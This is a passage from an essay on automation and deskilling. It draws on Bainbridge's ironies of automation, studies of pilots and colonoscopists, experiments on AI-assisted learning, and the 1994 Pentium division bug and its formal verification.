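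Others are trying to design for reskilling now. Janet Rafner and Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University want organizations to track growth in people's abilities alongside technical progress, much as companies track carbon emissions alongside profits. Their measures include how capable employees feel when using AI. Beane wants developers to build AI systems around skill development from the start. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research wants training to concentrate on new critical-thinking skills for working with AI. Kevin Crowston of Syracuse University proposes a set of "non-negotiable" skills that everyone should keep, such as verifying a calculation.

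These are mostly proposals for what organizations could do, and they don't show how often it works. The warnings about lost trainees are largely forecasts, and Sherson says deskilling will become visible only in hindsight. The older evidence gives some support to both sides, since British jobs did demand more skill in the 1980s, but the people who had least to begin with gained least. There is no general reason to expect the effects of AI to be better or worse than that.

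Much depends on who decides how to use the time that AI saves. A university could let students spend it designing their own experiments, or it could admit fewer students. Braverman thought that education would do workers little good unless they also gained authority over their work. Similarly, a student who learns to design experiments but spends every day approving a model's designs will have few chances to use what they learned.

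## Why automation still needs skilled people

By the early 1980s, long before AI models arrived, many operators in industries such as chemicals spent their shifts watching automatic controllers run the plant, ready to step in if something went wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation could make the operator's job harder, even though designers often automated a plant because they thought operators were unreliable.

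Her argument has four steps:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest.
2. People therefore have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and people get little practice while the machine does the work.
4. People are bad at watching for faults that rarely happen.

### Taking over from a machine

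When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make a few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Beginners overshoot, correct too far and overshoot again. According to Bainbridge, a once-skilled operator who has spent years only monitoring the process may perform like a beginner. That operator also takes over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

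Knowledge fades too, because people most easily remember what they often use. Bainbridge mentions a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations wouldn't have. Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

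Experiments had shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm can do it for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Plants sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

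Bainbridge thought there was a more serious problem. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better and faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator can't redo them in time, so they can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task." That is too strong when answers are easy to check. A student can test Osano's eigenvector with two lines of multiplication, without knowing how to find one. But it's a fair description of work where checking an answer takes as much skill as producing it.

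### Why reliability reduces practice

Bainbridge's argument suggests that a tool's reliability is why people will lack the skill it replaces when they need it. People who make the calculator objection usually treat that reliability as a reason to stop worrying about the lost skill. Bainbridge concluded that "the most successful automated systems, with rare need for manual intervention," may need the greatest investment in training. *The Institutional Window* later expressed this reliability paradox as a formula.

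Suppose one controller fails every month and another fails once in ten years. Over ten years, the first controller's operator deals with 120 failures and the second's deals with one, possibly without ever having seen anything like it. The second controller is still the better choice unless an unpracticed response does more than 120 times as much damage as a practiced one. That is very unlikely for a calculator but quite possible in a chemical plant, where a practiced operator might lose a batch and an unpracticed one might cause an explosion.

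Bainbridge suggested letting operators of automated plants take manual control for a short time each shift, or practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously," because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is too late. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching to manual control. She took this as a sign of how much people value their skill, and running the plant manually would also have given them practice.

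### Which skills pilots kept

Airline pilots are a good test of the argument because they learn to fly by hand and then spend most of their careers supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Only two said they ever practiced with all the automatic aids off, and none still practiced navigating by radio beacon, although all had trained in it.

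The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. When they flew the arrival manually using basic instruments, they left the assigned course only once in 48 opportunities. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes somewhat more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each leg of the route. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Almost all could still tune the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

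The researchers also disabled some cockpit warnings and introduced faults. The pilots found it easier to notice a problem than to work out what to do about it. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 said something was wrong, but five never compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, the pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they had to navigate themselves. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Perhaps pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing keep the skill, which would be encouraging for anyone who supervises an AI model. But the study had only 16 pilots, and the correlation may just mean that people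 who concentrate badly also navigate badly.

We also can't tell from this study how much the pilots' skills had faded, because nobody had given them the same test earlier in their careers. Still, an earlier experiment on pilots who stopped flying for four months found the same pattern, in which hand-eye skills lasted and cognitive skills deteriorated.

### Work that can wait

When a pocket calculator stops working, no one is in immediate danger, and the user can find a pencil, work slowly, look up a forgotten method and start again after a mistake. Bainbridge recognized that this makes a big difference. She thought the solution was straightforward when a process could shut down automatically at little cost, and she wrote that people working without time pressure "can be impressive problem solvers."

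Skills can fade in unhurried work too. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants by the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team. The accountants had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Unlike a pilot with a faulty altimeter, though, an accountant can usually spend an afternoon relearning a forgotten procedure.

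Scientific checking, like arithmetic, can usually wait. A researcher who doubts a proof can put it aside for a week, ask a colleague or learn the missing mathematics, so Bainbridge's point about sudden takeover rarely applies. Her points about fading skills and poor monitoring are more relevant, because a flawed proof or plot doesn't set off an alarm, and a researcher who suspects nothing has no reason to recompute. Checking also requires skills such as keeping track of a long argument and diagnosing an odd result, which are closer to the skills the pilots had trouble with than to steering an aircraft.

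A supervisor who didn't do the analysis is also a bit like an operator who has just walked into the control room. They need time to learn which data the model left out and which approaches it tried first. If an AI agent produces results faster than the supervisor can read them, the supervisor faces some of the operator's time pressure, even though no single result is urgent. Bainbridge thought that if people had to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed they could follow, even if this was less efficient. For AI research tools, that could mean accepting a longer proof because its steps are easier to check.

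### Experienced doctors and colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After the tool arrived, the clinics used it only on some days. The study is the source of the six-point fall in doctors' unaided detection rate that Appiah discusses.

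The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 patients after (22.4 percent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did. Each of the 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

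The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the groups probably differed in other ways, and that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find. The study also had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, so other changes at the clinics that winter could have contributed to the fall.

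Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that two other measures didn't fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is only partly convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result, but the data were too noisy to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change at all, which is better evidence against a serious loss, although there were few to count.

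Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years, especially as they still did many examinations without AI. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to having help. A missed adenoma is just as bad for the patient either way, but inattention might be easier to reverse than lost skill.

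Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked at what happened once the tool was gone. (Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.) Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across:

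| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may therefore have been an effect that disappears after people stop using AI.

That would fit both studies, but the Norwegian one isn't a strong test of whether dependence harms experts. AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results even while they were using it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose anything. The data are also statistically compatible with a fall from 28.3 percent to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors had had more practice by the last phase, and the resulting improvement could have hidden a loss. Three of them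 did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection held up over three years of AI use. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, calls the result a "reassuring signal," though Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may improve for other reasons over such a long period. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right, at least for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it is a weak basis for predicting what will happen to experts in general.

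### People who are still learning

The evidence that AI use harms skills is stronger for people learning something new than for experts. In Bastani's experiment, students with an unrestricted chatbot did better in practice but worse on the exam. Cash, Kelly and colleagues, in *Is AI making us stupid?*, expect people who hand work over to AI entirely to lose existing skills and fail to learn new ones, though an expert who loses some skill at least has something to relearn from.

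In the main experiment on programmers, described in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. Half could use an AI assistant that could produce the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

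The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67 percent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could have been due to chance. The largest gap in scores was on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. Participants without AI had run into more errors while working and had to fix them, so they probably got more practice at this. The result goes against the commercial interest of Anthropic, which published the study and sells AI coding tools.

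Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding averaged 39 percent. The seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent, close to the average of the group without AI. The two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86 percent. But the participants chose these approaches themselves, and two people are far too few to justify recommending a method. The assistant used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents, because users don't have to think through each request.

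*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with 1,222 adults in all. Some participants worked through a set of problems with an AI assistant that already had the solutions. A typical fraction problem was (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

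| Last three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could pass that test without understanding fractions. The second experiment screened everyone beforehand, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, while the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In that experiment, people who said they mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. These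 groups were self-selected too, although they had done about equally well beforehand.

The experiments don't show skill fading in the ordinary sense, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just done about a dozen problems themselves and were better warmed up. Liu and colleagues also suspect that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and more tiring. If so, AI could discourage the effort through which people learn. More reliable models wouldn't solve this problem, since the assistant in these experiments already gave correct answers.

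*Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, concluded that language models helped software developers acquire skills, especially in programming languages that were complex, poorly documented or changing quickly. It used Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT as a natural experiment and compared developers' activity in Italy, France and Portugal. One might have expected a similar benefit in Shen and Tamkin's study, which used Trio, a fairly new and less familiar library. But activity records show what developers do while they have access to a model, and Shen and Tamkin tested what people knew without one, so a developer could start using a new language sooner with AI and still understand it less well.

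### Years of use

The experiments by Liu and colleagues lasted about 15 minutes and the programming study about an hour. Both tested people immediately afterwards, so neither shows whether the disadvantage lasts until the next day. It might build up over years of daily use, or people might catch up once they had to work alone.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, with data from millions of interactions on a commercial math-learning platform over almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. It finds that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned. The study compared problems that AI could solve more or less easily, and supervised with unsupervised work, rather than assigning students to use AI or not, so the result depends on those comparisons being fair.

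The long-term evidence on older technology concerns general cognition rather than particular skills. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies, with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Cash and colleagues likewise think that basic abilities such as attention and working memory may be more resilient than particular skills. This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that AI will make people generally less intelligent, but it doesn't show whether a statistician who uses AI every day will still be able to spot a bad analysis.

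*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Controlled studies can measure learning but include only a small share of the people using AI. AI companies' usage data cover far more people but don't show what they are learning to do without AI. Getting better evidence would mean following trainees for years and regularly testing them without the tool.

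Whom a study follows matters as much as how long it runs. Today's senior scientists learned their subjects before these models existed, like the former manual operators in Bainbridge's plants. Even a twenty-year study of them would only show how slowly established skills fade. It could find almost no decline even if their students never acquired the same skills.

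## The Pentium division error of 1994

Studies of skill measure what people can do without a tool, but they don't show how people find out that a trusted tool is wrong. The history of Intel's Pentium processor is more useful for that. Intel released the chip in 1993, and nearly every one it shipped before 1995 got a tiny fraction of divisions wrong. Arithmetic is the standard example of work that people can safely hand to a machine, and division has an exact specification. Even so, more than a year passed before someone outside Intel, a mathematician counting prime numbers, found the fault.

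### A wrong count of primes

Thomas Nicely of Lynchburg College in Virginia was studying twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The reciprocals of all the twin primes add up to a finite number, and Nicely wanted a better estimate of it. He ran the calculation on several ordinary PCs, partly to show that they could do the work of a supercomputer, according to MathWorks' *Pentium Division Bug Revisited*. He added a Pentium machine in March 1994.

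*Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) describes the checks Nicely had built into his program. The program recalculated some values that others had published, such as the number of primes below a given limit. It also calculated each reciprocal in two ways. One used the processor's floating-point unit, the circuitry for numbers with fractional parts, which gives about 19 digits. The other used software that gave 26 digits and relied mostly on whole-number arithmetic.

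On June 13, 1994, his count of the primes below 20 trillion disagreed with the published value. He suspected his own program, which was about 3,000 lines long. During the search he found that his compiler, the software that translated his code into machine instructions, produced faulty code under certain settings. That was a real bug, and for some time he believed it was the whole explanation. He worked around it, rewrote parts of the program and started again on September 10. (He later concluded that the June error had probably come from the Pentium's remainder instructions, which use the same circuitry as division.)

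On October 4 Nicely noticed a new discrepancy. For primes up to a trillion, the Pentium's sum of reciprocals differed from the sum on a PC with a 486, Intel's previous processor. Computers round off most fractions, so small disagreements are normal, but this one was orders of magnitude larger than rounding could explain. He narrowed the range until he had traced the difference to one pair of twin primes, and then to a single operation. For 1/824,633,702,441, the 486 gave 1.21265962941 × 10⁻¹² and the Pentium gave 1.21265962489 × 10⁻¹², which agree only in the first nine digits.

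The chip was still only one of several suspects, so he tested them in turn:

| Suspect | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Turned off its optimizations, then repeated the division in another language and in a spreadsheet | Error remained |
| Motherboard | Tried a Pentium on another manufacturer's board | Error remained |
| Bus, which carries data between components | Tried a 486 with the same type of bus | No error |
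| Floating-point unit | Switched it off on the Pentium | Error disappeared |

The search was less tidy than the table suggests. In one early test, Nicely tried to switch off the floating-point unit and the error persisted, apparently because the unit was still on. On October 22 he tried a third Pentium, on display in an office supply store, and got the same wrong answer. By then, more than four months after the first bad count, he was certain that the chip was at fault.

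### Working out the design from its mistakes

Intel's support staff couldn't explain the problem, so on October 30 Nicely emailed several people who probably had access to other Pentiums. Within days his message reached an internet newsgroup. One of its readers, Andreas Kaiser in Germany, computed the reciprocals of about 25 billion random numbers and posted the 23 that came out wrong.

Tim Coe, who designed floating-point circuits for another company, saw the list. He didn't own a Pentium. Coe explains in *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug* that he wrote the numbers out in binary and found that nearly all of them contained the same pattern, shifted by some power of 4. From this he inferred that the chip divided in base 4, producing two binary digits of the answer at a time. He also used the rarity of the errors to infer what kind of adding circuit the chip probably used.

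Coe then built a model of the divider and used it to search for larger errors. It predicted a large error in 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, so he tried the division on a demonstration machine at a computer store. The correct answer begins 1.33382045, but the Pentium's begins 1.33373907. Multiplying the answer by 3,145,727 should give back 4,195,835, but on the Pentium it gave 4,195,579, which is 256 too low. In *details of FDIV bug in Pentium* (Coe, 1994), he put the error at one part in about 16,000.

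Andrew Schulman, who wrote the introduction to Coe's article, tried the same division on an eight-digit calculator that had come free with a $19.95 electronic thesaurus. Every digit the calculator displayed was correct, while the answer from his $3,000 Pentium computer was wrong from the fifth digit on.

### Five wrong cells in a table

In school long division, we guess a digit of the answer, multiply, subtract, and repeat with the remainder. The Pentium used a faster version called SRT, after its three inventors. It works in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The negative digits can correct an earlier guess that was slightly too high. For example, someone dividing 87 by 3 could write 3 in the tens place, find that 30 × 3 is 90, and correct the overshoot by writing −1 in the units place, since 30 − 1 = 29.

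Each guess at a digit of the quotient only had to be close, so the chip could look up the digit in a table instead of calculating it. The leading binary digits of the remainder and the divisor selected one of the table's 2,048 cells, which held the next digit. Five of the cells that a division could reach held 0 when they should have held 2.

Let *r* be the current remainder divided by the divisor, and let *q* be the digit from the table. The next value of *r* is then

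4(*r* − *q*)

and, as Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*, explains, it must stay between −8/3 and 8/3. The reason is that even if every remaining digit is 2, they can only add up to 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + …, which is 8/3. If *r* is ever larger than that, no choice of later digits can make up the difference.

In Coe's example, the chip starts by scaling both numbers to between 1 and 2, which makes the divisor 1.4999995. The scaling also halves the quotient, so *r* starts at 0.667, and the chip undoes this at the end. The division then goes as follows:

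| Step | *r* | Digit *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.332 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.329 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.318 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.271 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.084 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.336 | −1 |
| 8 | 2.657 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.628 | 0 (should be 2) |

The right digit at step 9 would have made the next *r* 4 × (2.628 − 2), or about 2.51, which is within the limit. The chip used 0 instead, which made *r* 10.51 and the remainder itself about 15.77. The circuit could only represent numbers from −8 to 8, so the remainder wrapped around, like a car's odometer, to 15.77 − 16 = −0.23, and the chip continued dividing from that value.

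The lost 16 accounts for the 256. The chip had first divided 4,195,835 by 2²², then multiplied the remainder by 4 in each of nine steps. Undoing both operations gives 16 × 2²² ÷ 4⁹ = 256.

Errors are rarer than we might expect from five bad cells out of 2,048. Edelman proves that a division can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below it, and only if the divisor has a run of six 1s in certain binary places. The division also can't reach a bad cell before the ninth step, so the first eight base-4 digits are always right, which limits the size of the error.

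### A copying slip or a mathematical mistake

Intel said its engineers had calculated the table correctly but that a script for transferring it to the chip had left out a few entries. Halfhill (1995), in *The Truth Behind the Pentium Bug*, repeats this explanation and adds that nobody checked the table on the chip against the original.

Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined a faulty Pentium under a microscope and reconstructed the table from the pattern of its transistors. It lacked 16 entries, not five, but the other 11 do no harm because no division ever reaches them. All 16 lie along one edge of the table, where a wrong formula for that edge would have left them out. Shirriff concludes that the engineers copied the table correctly but had made a mistake in the mathematics. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had already suspected this without seeing inside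 the chip. Their explanation is more convincing than Intel's, since a copying slip would be unlikely to remove exactly the entries that a wrong formula would. Shirriff suggests that Intel's account may be technically true if the "script" was the program that generated the table.

The Pentium had a built-in test that ran through every cell of the table and compared a checksum with the expected value. This test could detect a chip that had left the factory with a damaged table, but not the division error, because the expected values were themselves wrong. Halfhill thought somebody should have checked the chip against the engineers' original table, but that would have failed for the same reason. To find the mistake, someone had to compare the table with the mathematics of division.

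Ordinary testing could also easily miss the error. Pratt points out that engineers who believe a cell is unreachable won't write a test for it, and that a proof checked by hand can make them more confident even when they are wrong. This is an argument for having a computer check the proof.

### One error in 9 billion, or one in 400

Everyone accepted that dividing two random numbers would fail about once in 9 billion times, but they disagreed about how often a spreadsheet user would get an error. Intel estimated one error every 27,000 years, while IBM Research (1994) estimated one every 24 days.

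| | Intel | IBM |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division fails | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| Divisions per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million |
| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days |

IBM's estimated failure rate per division was 90 times Intel's, but it assumed 4,200 times as many divisions, so most of the gap between their estimates came from assumptions about how people used the chip. IBM, which sold a competing chip, assumed that a spreadsheet did nearly 4,700 divisions a second and that its user spent 15 minutes a day recalculating. Gwennap replied in *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* that recalculating a spreadsheet mostly repeats the same divisions, and a division that was right the first time will be right again.

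IBM's better argument was that people tend to work with short decimals such as 4.1 and 1.1, while Intel had assumed that every pattern of binary digits was equally likely. A computer can't store either number exactly in binary, so 4.1 − 1.1 comes out slightly below 3. In binary, numbers just below 3 contain long runs of 1s, which the error requires.

In one test, Pratt took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each to make what he called "bruised integers", and divided one by another. About one division in 400 had an error of at least one part in a million. For example, 4.999999 ÷ 14.999999 should be 0.33333329, but the Pentium gave 0.333329. Shirriff considers such cases contrived, and argues that people whose numbers are already off by a millionth can't care much about a little extra inaccuracy.

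In another test, which is harder to dismiss, Pratt started with only the number 1 and had a program add, subtract, multiply and divide at random, reusing the results. The first 50 million divisions produced 12 errors, about one in 4 million. Some of these errors had little effect for a long time, then spread to about 1,700 later results. Pratt told the Stanford University News Service, in *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, that Intel had assumed random data, whereas he and IBM had assumed random programs.

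So no single error rate applied to every user. Intel examined 510 spreadsheets from its own departments and said they confirmed its estimate. Halfhill thought a fair test would need an independent sample from many companies, but nobody ran one.

Experience mostly supported Intel. According to Notebook Archive's *A Discussion of and Fix for the Pentium FDIV Bug* (2018), the makers of the mathematical software Mathematica found no natural occurrence of the error in their large set of routine tests, and no user had reported one. Nicely's workplace kept two computers with faulty chips available to the public for five years. It offered a reward to anyone who found an error caused by the flaw without using code contrived to produce it, but nobody ever claimed the reward. Shirriff knows of no one but Nicely who noticed the error in real use.

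But a lack of complaints is weak evidence when the failure is silent. Gwennap worried mainly that the chip gave a wrong answer with no other sign of trouble, whereas most hardware faults crash the computer. *The Pentium Problem* notes that users could find out whether they had been affected only by repeating their calculations on other machines. Nicely reasoned that since about a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without noticing the error, either it hardly mattered to them or nearly all of them were extremely careless. He thought it hardly mattered, and he was probably right, given how rare and small most of the errors were.

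### What Intel already knew

Intel had found the error itself in May or June 1994, at about the time Nicely got his first wrong count. Shirriff reports that Intel's view was "This doesn't even qualify as an errata." The company corrected the design for future chips but told neither its customers nor its own support desk. When Nicely called on October 24, the staff could only promise him an answer. An Intel manager finally told him on November 2 that his analysis was essentially correct and that the company had noticed the problem during its own testing.

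According to Dr. Dobb's, Nicely then signed a nondisclosure agreement with Intel and stopped talking about the error until complaints about his silence led Intel to say that he could discuss his earlier work.

At first, Intel offered to replace chips only for people who needed great accuracy. MathWorks' *The Pentium Papers* describes how Intel interviewed callers to decide who qualified. Users had to show that they needed correct division, although most had no way to estimate their own risk. IBM suspended its Pentium sales on December 12, and on December 20 Intel gave in and offered a replacement to everyone. In January 1995, Intel announced a charge of $475 million.

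Nicely thought that correcting the flaw wasn't worth more than $100 million and that fewer than 1 percent of users would ever be affected. Months later, few people had asked for a new chip. Another result, cheaper and perhaps more useful, was that Intel began to publish its list of known Pentium faults. Microprocessor Report's *The Upside of the Pentium Bug* says that the publication's staff had been asking for such lists for more than five years and would probably never have got them otherwise.

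### What detection needed

Nicely is sometimes presented as a lone user who spotted a bad chip. In fact he depended on several things that most users didn't have:

- **Published values.** Other mathematicians had already counted the primes below 20 trillion, so he could see that his count was wrong. The sums he was calculating for the first time had no published values to check against.
- **A second method.** His higher-precision software should have exposed the bad reciprocals, but it relied on a little floating-point arithmetic of its own, so its results were slightly wrong too. The two sums differed by less than the expected rounding error. Slotosch and colleagues' warning about backup tools that share a component applies exactly.
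- **Older hardware.** The 486 divided by a different method, one binary digit at a time, and had no table to get wrong.
- **A sense of scale.** The machines would have disagreed slightly even if both had worked perfectly. Nicely knew how much disagreement to expect.
- **An outside expert.** Coe showed that the error could reach the fifth digit. Cleve Moler of MathWorks, which makes the mathematical software MATLAB, had been "curious but not alarmed" until Coe's example helped to change his mind.

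Expertise was just as important for the repair. Coe, Moler and others wrote software that checked each divisor for the dangerous pattern and, if it was there, multiplied both numbers by 15/16 before dividing. This leaves the answer the same but moves the divisor to a safe part of the table. Coe had concluded from his trials that a dangerous divisor needed at least eight 1s in a row, but a proof he worked out with Peter Tang showed that six were enough. A repair based on the trials alone would have let some errors through.

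### Whether the system worked

A defender of the calculator objection could cite this episode as support. The chip failed about once in 9 billion random divisions, yet one user noticed the error within eight months of buying the chip. Coe had explained much of the fault by mid-November, outsiders soon had a software fix, and every owner could eventually get a replacement chip. Nobody has documented any serious harm. If people can detect an arithmetic error this rare, relying on machines for arithmetic seems reasonable.

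A critic would answer that the fault came to light only because those supports existed, and that luck played a part. Shirriff observes that Intel would have found more frequent errors before selling the chip, and that no customer would have noticed much rarer ones. If Nicely had replaced all his old computers with Pentiums, they would have agreed on the same wrong reciprocals. It also helped that the chip got the same division wrong every time, so anyone with a spreadsheet could confirm the error in a minute. Some early 386 processors had multiplied wrongly only at particular temperatures and voltages, which made that fault much harder to demonstrate.

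Both accounts fit the facts, but the critic's is more useful for judging other tools. The successful outcome is evidence about tools with similar supports, and a tool without them could fail just as often without anybody finding out. It is a separate question how many people with Nicely's or Coe's skills are enough, but in 1994 a handful did most of the work of finding and analyzing the error for about a million users.

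Coe could reconstruct the Pentium's divider because he understood how long division works, and his article sets out the faulty calculation by hand, in base 4, one subtraction at a time. This understanding is somewhat different from the skill that calculators had replaced, which was doing long division quickly. Nobody found the error through speed, and people could safely lose it because some of them still understood the method.

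Nicely recommended running a calculation in two entirely different ways, preferably on different systems, if someone's life or well-being depends on it. He thought chips were among the least likely causes of a wrong result. In the years after the affair, he came across more than fifty other machine errors, from causes such as defective memory and failing disks. In several of those cases, he had no reason to doubt the answer until a second machine gave a different one.

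## Verifying tools with and without a specification

Nicely could show that the Pentium was wrong because a division has a right answer that doesn't depend on any machine. The IEEE 754 standard, first published in 1985, defines that answer for most computers. Computers have to round most fractions, so the standard requires the result of dividing exactly and then rounding once, by a fixed rule, to a number the computer can store. On a machine that kept only four decimal digits, the correct answer to 2 ÷ 3 would be 0.6667, and 0.6666 would be an error whether or not anyone minded.

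Intel and its critics agreed on which of the Pentium's answers were wrong, but disagreed about how much the errors mattered. A specification defines the correct answers before anyone tests the tool, but someone still has to check the tool against it. The floating-point standard was eight years old when Intel released the Pentium, and the chip still gave some wrong answers.

### Checking every case at once

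Testing every possible division is impractical. In double precision, which much scientific software uses, each number has 2⁵² possible fractional parts, so there are about 2 × 10³¹ pairs to divide. At a billion divisions a second, that would take about 640 trillion years.

Engineers can avoid this with *formal verification*, a mathematical proof, usually done with a computer's help, that a design meets its specification. *Bit-Level Analysis of an SRT Divider Circuit* (Bryant, 1996) showed that formal verification would have caught the Pentium error. Bryant's method turns a circuit into a decision diagram, a graph of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the input. If the questions come in a fixed order and the computer simplifies the graph as far as possible, two circuits that compute the same thing have identical diagrams. Comparing the diagrams therefore checks every input at once.

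The diagrams for a whole divider would be far too large, because they grow exponentially with the length of the numbers, so Bryant checked a single step. His specification had two rules for *r*, the remainder divided by the divisor. Each step must turn *r* into 4(*r* − *q*) and keep it between −8/3 and 8/3.

Every division starts with *r* inside this range. If a step that starts inside the range always ends inside it, *r* stays inside it however many steps the division takes, so checking one step is enough.

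Bryant built the step from Coe's reconstruction of the divider, using about 1,100 logic gates, and added a checking circuit of about 4,300. The check took about ten minutes on a workstation. It passed with the correct table and failed when he changed the five entries from 2 to 0. Unlike the Pentium's built-in test, it would have caught the wrong entries whatever their cause. The method could also generate the table by listing the digits that each cell could safely hold.

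The ten-minute check didn't cover rounding or exponents, and Bryant wrote that verifying a complete design against the IEEE standard was still well beyond the tools of the day. People also had to write the specification, and he admitted that building checking circuits was tedious and prone to error. But he thought companies should compare the cost of such checks with the cost of the errors they might otherwise miss, and the error in this case had cost $475 million.

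Chip makers came to accept this view. Soon after the Pentium affair, AMD, Intel's main rival, obtained a machine-checked proof that the core of the division routine in its K5 processor was correct. For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel used formal verification as its main check on the part of the chip that carries out instructions.

### When nobody can write down the right answer

Nobody can write a specification like Bryant's for "summarize this literature." Parts of the task can be specified, since every paper the summary cites should exist and every number should match its source. But a summary could pass both tests and still leave out the one trial that casts doubt on all the others. Two competent reviewers would write different summaries, and each might find fault with the other's.

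The task "design this study" is similar. A formula can give the number of participants needed to detect an effect of a given size, but no formula determines which effect is worth looking for, or whether the participants are enough like the people the researchers want to know about.

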